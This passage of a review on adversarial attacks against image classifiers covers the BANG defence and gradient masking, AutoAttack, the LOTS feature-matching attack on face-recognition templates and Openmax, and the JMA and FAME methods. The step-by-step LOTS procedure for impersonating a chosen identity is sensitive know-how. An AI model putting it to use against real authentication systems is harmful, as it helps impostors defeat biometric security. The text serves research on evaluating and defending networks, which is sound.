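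Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) confirm this fading influence in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*. They show that with softmax loss, an image's influence on the weights through its correct-class score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. An image at $p = 0.99$ has a fiftieth of the influence of one at $p = 0.5$. They proposed a different remedy, a bonus in the loss for confident correct answers, and report that it widened the gaps between class scores and helped against attacks.

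However, the theory doesn't explain why an image can be confidently classified and still be a small pixel change away from another class. Stalling explains adversarial examples only if this can happen, because an image's influence on training fades only when the network becomes confident. With two classes, an image that has only just crossed the boundary has $p$ near 0.5 and still has a fairly strong influence. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) also attributes narrow margins to the usual loss, but through a constraint on where the boundary can lie rather than through stalling.

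BANG enlarges the small gradients. At each layer, let $g_i$ be the L2 norm of the gradient of image $i$'s loss with respect to the layer's output, and $g_{\max}$ the largest such norm in the batch. BANG multiplies image $i$'s contribution to the weight update by

$$s_i = \left(\frac{g_{\max}}{g_i}\right)^{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \epsilon\left(1 - \frac{g_i}{g_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the balancing and has nothing to do with an attack's budget. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, a gradient one tenth of the largest has $\rho_i = 0.72$, and $10^{0.72}$ is about 5.2:

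| Size relative to the largest | Multiplied by | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.38 |

The order stays the same, but the differences shrink. A second parameter, $\beta$, multiplies the whole update and acts as an extra learning rate. The method needs no adversarial examples and adds almost no computation. But it has to be used from the start of training, because fine-tuning an ordinary network with BANG gave much less robustness.

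### What BANG changed

The group tested BANG on LeNet with MNIST digits and on a small five-layer network with CIFAR-10. On each dataset they trained one network for every combination of 13 values of $\epsilon$ and 13 of $\beta$, and listed six of the results beside two ordinary networks. An attack counted as a success if it changed the class at all, however visible the damage. The table compares one ordinary network with one BANG network on each dataset (B1 for MNIST and B0 for CIFAR-10):

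| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, BANG | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, BANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.16% | 99.22% | 79.59% | 79.26% |
| FGS success | 90.33% | 1.68% | 96.52% | 34.27% |
| HC1 success | 99.53% | 94.19% | 98.97% | 95.94% |
| Mean L-infinity norm, HC1 | 122.60 | 201.84 | 18.15 | 55.52 |
| Mean PASS, HC1 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Errors under strong random noise | about 20% | 3% | 46.0% | 39.1% |

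For the last row, the group took 100 images per class that both networks classified correctly throughout training, and added random noise to each 1,000 times. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 100 grey levels on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10, which a viewer would easily notice.

The fall in FGS success is the most striking result, but the BANG paper itself gives the main reason to distrust it. Rozsa and colleagues report that almost every failed FGS attempt on MNIST, and most on CIFAR-10, occurred where the slope of the loss was exactly zero at every pixel ("blank gradients"), so FGS had no direction to follow.

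### How a gradient becomes exactly zero

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this can happen. For softmax loss, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and all the other probabilities are almost 0, so every term nearly vanishes and the computer may round the result to zero.

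Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 changes those of the earlier image from 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for truck to 900, 700 and 100. Every image keeps the same ranking of classes, so no decision boundary moves. But the probability of dog is now about $e^{-200}$, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store, and the gradient becomes zero, so FGS fails completely. HC1 starts from the logits without using these probabilities, so it still finds the same adversarial image.

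BANG's results resemble this pattern, since FGS failed and HC1 still succeeded. The group had also noticed that LeNet networks trained with BANG made very confident classifications even when they were wrong, and added a dropout layer partly to reduce this. They don't report the logits, so saturation is the likely but unproven cause of the blank gradients. FGS did fool the MNIST network on a few images, with an average L-infinity norm of only 5.52, against 40.51 on the ordinary network. This also suggests saturation, because these were presumably the uncertain images, which lay close to a boundary and still had usable gradients.

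This is gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. BANG wasn't among the nine, and their paper appeared only around the time BANG was published.

### Is there a real gain underneath?

Masking of this kind doesn't explain everything in the table. Multiplying the logits would leave the HC1 images unchanged, but on CIFAR-10 the HC1 perturbations became three times as large by the L-infinity norm, so something else about the networks' response to images had changed. It is less clear that the boundaries had moved farther from the images, because HC1 searches along only one line and can miss closer examples. On the ordinary MNIST network, HC1 needed an average L-infinity norm of 122.60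 where FGS needed 40.51. Because HC1 overestimates the distance this much on an ordinary network, its results are weak evidence of the distance in a BANG network.

Random noise doesn't depend on gradients, so the better noise tolerance is probably a real gain, large on MNIST and modest on CIFAR-10. But as Szegedy and colleagues had shown, a network can tolerate noise well even when adversarial examples lie close to its inputs.

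An approximation used by Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, helps to separate confidence from distance. The L2 distance from an image of class $a$ to the boundary with class $b$ is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{|z_a - z_b|}{\|\nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_b\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is how fast that gap changes as the image changes. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the distance stays the same. Pushing correctly classified images to higher confidence, as BANG does, may widen the gap, but this increases the distance only if the denominator grows by a smaller factor. According to *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), adversarial training shrinks the gap. If it also moves the boundaries farther away, it must shrink the denominator by a larger factor.

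### Later tests and current guidance

A direct test of BANG under PGD or AutoAttack would settle much of this, but none appears to have been published. Jakubovitz and Giryes describe BANG but do not include it in their experiments. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists evolutionary stalling only as one proposed cause of adversarial examples.

Two of BANG's inventors, Rozsa and Boult, soon moved to another defence in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019). They called adversarial training with PGD the best existing method and did not include BANG in their MNIST comparison. They replaced the usual activation function, which can grow without limit, with a "tent" that returns zero for any input far from zero. They evaluated this defence with six attacks, a much broader test than BANG had received.

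Even so, their results show several of the warning signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

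The best tent network for MNIST kept an accuracy of 87.56% under one-step FGS and 88.37% under PGD, so the weaker attack did slightly more damage. FGS examples made on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 73.90%, further than those made on the tent network itself. DeepFool, which doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, left accuracy at 92.92%. BANG and the squared-loss attribute networks also show the third sign, since large shares of their images survived unlimited attacks.

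A defence can also pass all five checks and still depend on masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied such a defence, which adds random noise inside the network. Combined with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, one version appeared to raise a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence. Masking can also occur without randomness or an unusual component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable networks that lost only a few percent of their accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts, although an attack that worked around the masking succeeded almost every time.

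Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD, and one of these replaces the usual loss with a ratio of differences between logits:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat image this is $-(9-7)/(9-1) = -0.25$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at $-0.25$, so extreme confidence can't hide the direction in the same way. Square Attack, another of the four, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 published models and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10 points.

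## LOTS: attacking deep features in face recognition and open-set networks

Most of the attacks so far work on a network's class scores, but many face recognition systems compare deep features instead. When a person enrols, the system stores the deep feature of a photograph, or the average of several, as their gallery template. Later it computes the deep feature of a new photograph, the probe, and accepts the person if the distance between probe and template is below a threshold. An impostor has to bring the probe's deep feature within that distance of the template, and raising a class score doesn't do this directly.

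Loosening the threshold admits more impostors but turns away fewer genuine users. The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts, so a rate of 0.001 means one in 1,000. The distance is usually either Euclidean, the length of the difference between two feature vectors, or cosine, which depends only on the angle between them.

### Matching another image's features

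Sabour and colleagues had published an attack on deep features in 2016. It takes a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$ and looks for an image near the source whose features resemble the guide's. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the problem as

$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

where $\phi_k(I)$ is the deep feature at layer $k$ and $\delta$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Sabour and colleagues solved it with L-BFGS, the optimiser that had made Szegedy and colleagues' original attack slow. The idea doesn't depend on that optimiser. The attack library CleverHans has an implementation for which, according to its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the user simply chooses a layer, a step size and a number of steps.

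Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Exploring LOTS in Deep Neural Networks*, also did without L-BFGS. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), extends hot/cold from the logits to any layer, and they developed it into an attack on face recognition for the IJCB paper. For an image $x$ with deep feature $f(x)$ and a target feature $t$, it uses the gradient of half the squared distance:

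$$\eta = \nabla_x \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \| t - f(x) \|^2 \right)$$

The iterative version repeats four steps:

1. Compute $\eta$ for the current working image.
2. Divide $\eta$ by its largest absolute value, so that one pixel value moves by a full grey level and the others by that much or less.
3. Subtract the result from the working image, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 255.
4. Round a copy to whole numbers and submit it to the system. Stop if the system accepts the copy as the target, and otherwise continue from the unrounded image.

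Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and its features are $(a+b,\ a-b)$. It starts at (100, 120), with features (220, −20), and the target is (224, −18). The features fall short by 4 and 2. Raising $a$ raises both features, so its slope is $4 + 2 = 6$, while raising $b$ raises the first and lowers the second, which gives $4 - 2 = 2$. After scaling, $a$ rises by 1 and $b$ by a third:

| Step | Working image | Rounded copy | Features of the copy | Distance to target |
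|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 120) | (100, 120) | (220, −20) | 4.47 |
| 1 | (101, 120.33) | (101, 120) | (221, −19) | 3.16 |
| 2 | (102, 120.67) | (102, 121) | (223, −19) | 1.41 |
| 3 | (103, 121) | (103, 121) | (224, −18) | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, the attack would stop after the second step. Keeping the working image unrounded matters because rounding after every step could erase small changes, such as the third of a level here, before they added up.

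LOTS has no counterpart to $\delta$. It keeps the change small only by stopping as soon as it succeeds.

### Twelve attackers and 2,622 identities

For the IJCB paper, Rozsa and colleagues attacked VGG Face, a network trained to tell 2,622 people apart. The attackers were twelve actors with one photograph each. Six were among the 2,622 ("internal") and six were not ("external"). Each tried to pass as every other identity, for a total of more than 31,000 attempts per type of attack, each limited to 500 steps.

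The group compared three systems. One was the end-to-end network, which they attacked in two ways, by aiming at its softmax output or at the target's deep features. The other two compared deep features with gallery templates by Euclidean or cosine distance, with thresholds set at a false accept rate of 0.001. The table gives the results for the six external attackers, with PASS, the group's similarity score, averaged over them:

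| System and target of the attack | Success | Mean PASS |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, softmax output | 98.44% | 0.983 |
| End-to-end, deep features | 98.28–98.32% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance to template | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance to template | 100% | 0.992 |

The internal attackers did about as well on the end-to-end network, at 98.28% to 98.44%. Rozsa and colleagues report that these attackers reached all their targets on the two template systems, and conclude that systems built on deep features can be attacked more easily than the end-to-end network, and with less visible changes. The system was easiest to attack when it used cosine distance, although cosine distance recognised faces more accurately than Euclidean distance and is the usual choice in biometrics. This is another exception to the link between accuracy and robustness that the group had found on ImageNet, though here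 only the distance measure changed, not the network.

Eleven of the twelve attackers had a success rate of exactly 98.44% against the softmax output of the end-to-end network, which works out at 41 failures each. If failure depended on the attacker's face, the counts should vary more. The attackers probably failed on the same 41 or so identities, perhaps ones that this network almost never gives as an answer. If so, the 1.6% failure rate reflects a few unreachable classes and is weak evidence of how well end-to-end networks in general resist attack.

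An attack on the end-to-end network also had to make the target outscore 2,621 other identities, while an attack on a template system only had to bring the altered photograph within the threshold of one template, even if it was also close to others. At a false accept rate of 0.001, an unaltered photograph of a stranger would match two or three of the 2,622 templates on average. A stricter threshold would require larger changes and might reverse the order of the systems. The group expected LOTS to succeed at stricter thresholds too, but left open whether the changes would stay invisible.

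The differences in PASS were highly significant ($p < 0.00001$), which isn't surprising with so many attempts, but they were small. Every attacker's average was above 0.96 even on the end-to-end network, where the changes were most visible. The ranking also didn't hold for Denzel Washington and Pierce Brosnan, for whom aiming at the softmax output gave slightly less visible changes than aiming at the deep features.

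The attackers' faces mattered more than some of these differences between systems. Against the softmax output, Hugh Laurie's average PASS was 0.961 and Ewan McGregor's was 0.993. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that a distinctive face is farther from other faces and so needs larger changes, while an average one can be mistaken for many people. The experiments used only one photograph of each actor, so pose or lighting could explain some of the difference.

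The attacker needs the network's weights and the ability to edit the image file. The experiment covered one network and left out the triplet-loss embedding, an extra projection that many systems apply to deep features before comparing them. The group could not attack this embedding because the projection matrix for VGG Face was not public.

They also didn't try a physical attack, where the attacker can change only what is in front of the camera, not the photograph itself. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes such an attack, which uses infrared light against face embeddings. Its success depended heavily on the choice of victim, and attackers had a very high chance of computing a working example when their features were already close to the victim's.

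Systems like those LOTS attacked are still common. In *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) tests a system that uses cosine similarity and describes the standard design as detecting a face, computing its embedding (another word for its deep feature) and comparing that with a threshold. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) present a contest on adversarial attacks against face recognition, in which researchers from companies and universities took part.

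### How Openmax answers "unknown"

A softmax layer must divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns even random noise to one of them. Bendale and Boult proposed Openmax as a replacement in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). Openmax compares the logits, which they call the activation vector, with those typical of each class.

*MetaMax* (2022) describes Openmax step by step. After training, Openmax collects the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images and averages them within each class to get the class's mean activation vector. For each class, it then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the distances of the images farthest from the mean. When given a new image, Openmax uses this curve to estimate how unusual the image's distance from the class mean is.

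Openmax uses these estimates to reduce the few largest logits and moves what it has taken away to a new "unknown" class. If $v_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $w_i$ the fraction that Openmax keeps, then

$$\hat v_i = w_i v_i, \qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i (1 - w_i)\, v_i$$

and the usual softmax formula turns the revised scores into probabilities. Take the earlier image with logits of 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for truck. If its activation vector is far from the means of both cat and dog, Openmax might keep 40% of the cat score and 60% of the dog score. The scores become 3.6, 4.2 and 1, with 8.2 for "unknown", which then gets a probability of about 97%. If the vector is close to the cat mean, Openmax keeps nearly all of the cat score and the answer is still "cat".

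Bendale and Boult reported that Openmax corrected or rejected many adversarial images and many "fooling" images, which a network classifies confidently though they look like nothing to a person. But they had made these images against networks with an ordinary softmax layer. In the BMVC paper, Boult, Rozsa and Günther tested what happens when an attacker knows about Openmax and takes it into account.

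### Two kinds of target

In that paper, LOTS stands for "logits optimized targeting system", and it works only on the logits. Rozsa and colleagues ran it on BVLC-GoogLeNet with softmax and with Openmax. They started from eight ImageNet photographs, two unrecognisable patterns and two images of random noise. From each image, they tried to reach every other class, again within 500 steps.

They used two kinds of target. One, the class-aiming target, was a vector with 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other class, to push the network toward an extreme score. The other was the desired class's mean activation vector, which Openmax uses to represent the class.

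| Output layer | Target | Success, lowest to highest image | Average over the twelve images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | class-aiming | 99.0–100% | 99.8% |
| Softmax | class mean | 95.0–100% | 98.3% |
| Openmax | class-aiming | 64.5–91.0% | 79.9% |
| Openmax | class mean | 94.7–100% | 98.3% |

The drop to 79.9% fits how Openmax works. No natural image has logits of 100 and −100, so a step towards such a target can raise the desired score without bringing the activation vector near the class mean. Openmax then moves much of that score to "unknown". An attack that imitates the class mean avoids this. Openmax was a weak defence against both attacks, since even the cruder one succeeded four times out of five.

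The changes were also hard to see, with an average PASS of at least 0.988 for the eight photographs in every condition. Openmax correctly classified one photograph as a stingray with 92.2% confidence, but classified the altered version as a goldfish with 28.9% confidence. A system that required high confidence would have rejected the altered image, but LOTS stops at the first success without raising the confidence further.

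Keeping the class means secret might not help much. Rozsa and colleagues expected that an attacker could instead average the activation vectors of a few correctly classified images, though they did not test this. The results also weaken the argument in their ImageNet paper that Openmax would probably reject the stronger perturbations that carry over between networks. An attacker could aim for class means while making the images on another network, but these experiments don't show whether such images would still get past Openmax.

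### Why p = 0.741 does not prove equality

Rozsa and colleagues compared the PASS scores of matching attempts on Openmax and softmax and found no significant difference ($p = 0.741$). They concluded that, with class means as targets, the two systems are "equally vulnerable". If the true difference were zero, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 74% of the time, but many small differences in either direction would be just as compatible with the data. To show that two systems are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that all the plausible values are smaller.

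The scoring makes the result harder to interpret. A failed attempt counted as a PASS of 0, and an attempt whose target was already the image's class counted as 1. Successful attempts mostly scored between 0.95 and 1, so one failure affects the average as much as a hundred or more ordinary differences in visibility. The test therefore mostly compares success rates. The roughly 12,000 attempts also started from only twelve images, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would.

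The success rates are better evidence that, for these images and this network, Openmax gave almost no protection against an attack on its class means. They average 98.3% on both systems and differ by at most 0.5 points for any image.

### Finding a cheaper way to the target

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, criticise LOTS for moving towards one chosen point in feature space. They point out that the method doesn't control how much the image changes and that it needs example images of the target, which may not exist.

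The shortest route through feature space can be an expensive one in pixels. Suppose the features are $(10a,\ b)$, and an attacker can reach the target region by raising either the first feature by 10 or the second by 5. The second option is nearer in feature space, but it changes $b$ by five grey levels, whereas the first changes $a$ by only one. JMA, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, takes this cost into account. Its Jacobian matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each pixel. If the network is roughly linear nearby, the smallest perturbation that moves the outputs by $d$ has the squared length

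$$\|\delta\|^2 = d^T (J J^T)^{-1} d$$

and JMA looks for the $d$ that enters the target region at the lowest cost. If the first step doesn't get there because the network isn't linear, it takes a small step in that direction and recomputes $J$.

Tondi and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 test images per task. In three of the tasks, the networks represented each class by a code of several outputs, and a decoder chose the class with the best-matching code. In the fourth, VOC2012, the network judged 20 labels at once, and an attack succeeded only if every label came out as planned. JMA's ranges cover different step sizes:

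| Task | LOTS | JMA |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 40% | 93–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 78% | 95–100% |
| VOC2012 (20 labels) | 66% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, both attacks always succeeded, but LOTS distorted the images about twice as much. On VOC2012, LOTS got 97.9% of the individual labels right but often missed at least one. Tondi and colleagues suggest that this happened because its targets were averages of the logits of images that shared labels but could look very different, such as a crowded street and a football match.

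LOTS suits face recognition better than it suits these tasks. In face recognition, an impostor usually has a particular person in mind and can find photographs of them, so needing examples is a minor obstacle. The criticism about distortion matters more. In the IJCB experiment, LOTS moved directly toward each template and stopped at the threshold, although another point within the threshold may have required less distortion. Its PASS scores therefore show how visible the changes were with LOTS, and a better attack might need less visible changes and lead to a different ranking of the three systems. JMA's extra information takes more computation to obtain, because JMA needs the slopes of every output. With 2,000 classes, it took between about 160 and 446 seconds per image.

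### From attack to explanation

With the 2016 version of LOTS, Rozsa and colleagues wanted to show what each layer of a network captures, measure how stable those features are, and produce varied adversarial examples for training. In one experiment, they strengthened or weakened LeNet's internal response to a handwritten 4. Strengthening it at the convolutional layers made the digit thicker. Weakening it there changed the classification only after some pixel values had moved by more than 100 levels, whereas weakening it at later layers barely changed the image. On VGG Face, the patterns from early layers were also easier to interpret than those from late ones.

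Günther returned to this use ten years later in *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), which uses LOTS to show which parts of two photographs make a network classify them as the same person. Zhang and Günther alter one photograph step by step to lower the cosine similarity between the two, then take the absolute change in each pixel, blur it and display it as a heat map. The areas that changed most are those where small changes affect the similarity most. Raising the similarity instead highlights areas that make the faces seem different. On photographs of people wearing scarves, the first map mainly highlighted the eyes and forehead, and the second the covered mouth.

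To check the maps, Zhang and Günther removed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly face verification became less accurate. They also started without the pixels and restored the most important ones first. The table shows the average accuracy over each process for their largest network, on pairs of frontal and profile photographs. A good map gives a low figure for removal and a high one for restoration:

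| Method | Removing pixels | Restoring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91% | 85.21% |
| FGGB | 58.66% | 90.85% |
| CorrRISE | 56.31% | 96.07% |
| FAME | 55.82% | 96.24% |

FAME clearly beat Grad-CAM, a widely used method that works from a late layer's coarse feature map, but only slightly beat CorrRISE, which covers random patches of the image. On the most distant surveillance photographs, CorrRISE did better at removal and FAME did better at restoration.

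Zhang and Günther also used LOTS to test an assumption behind Grad-CAM, that each position in the feature map depends only on pixels in the matching area of the image. They altered the image to move the activation at one position towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed. In deeper networks, these pixels were often well outside the expected area, so enlarging a coarse map to the size of the image can highlight the wrong places.

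A map made this way shows where the score is sensitive to small changes, which may not be the evidence a person would point to. It is also slow to compute because FAME keeps the original limit of 500 steps, although Zhang and Günther found that fewer, larger steps gave similar maps.
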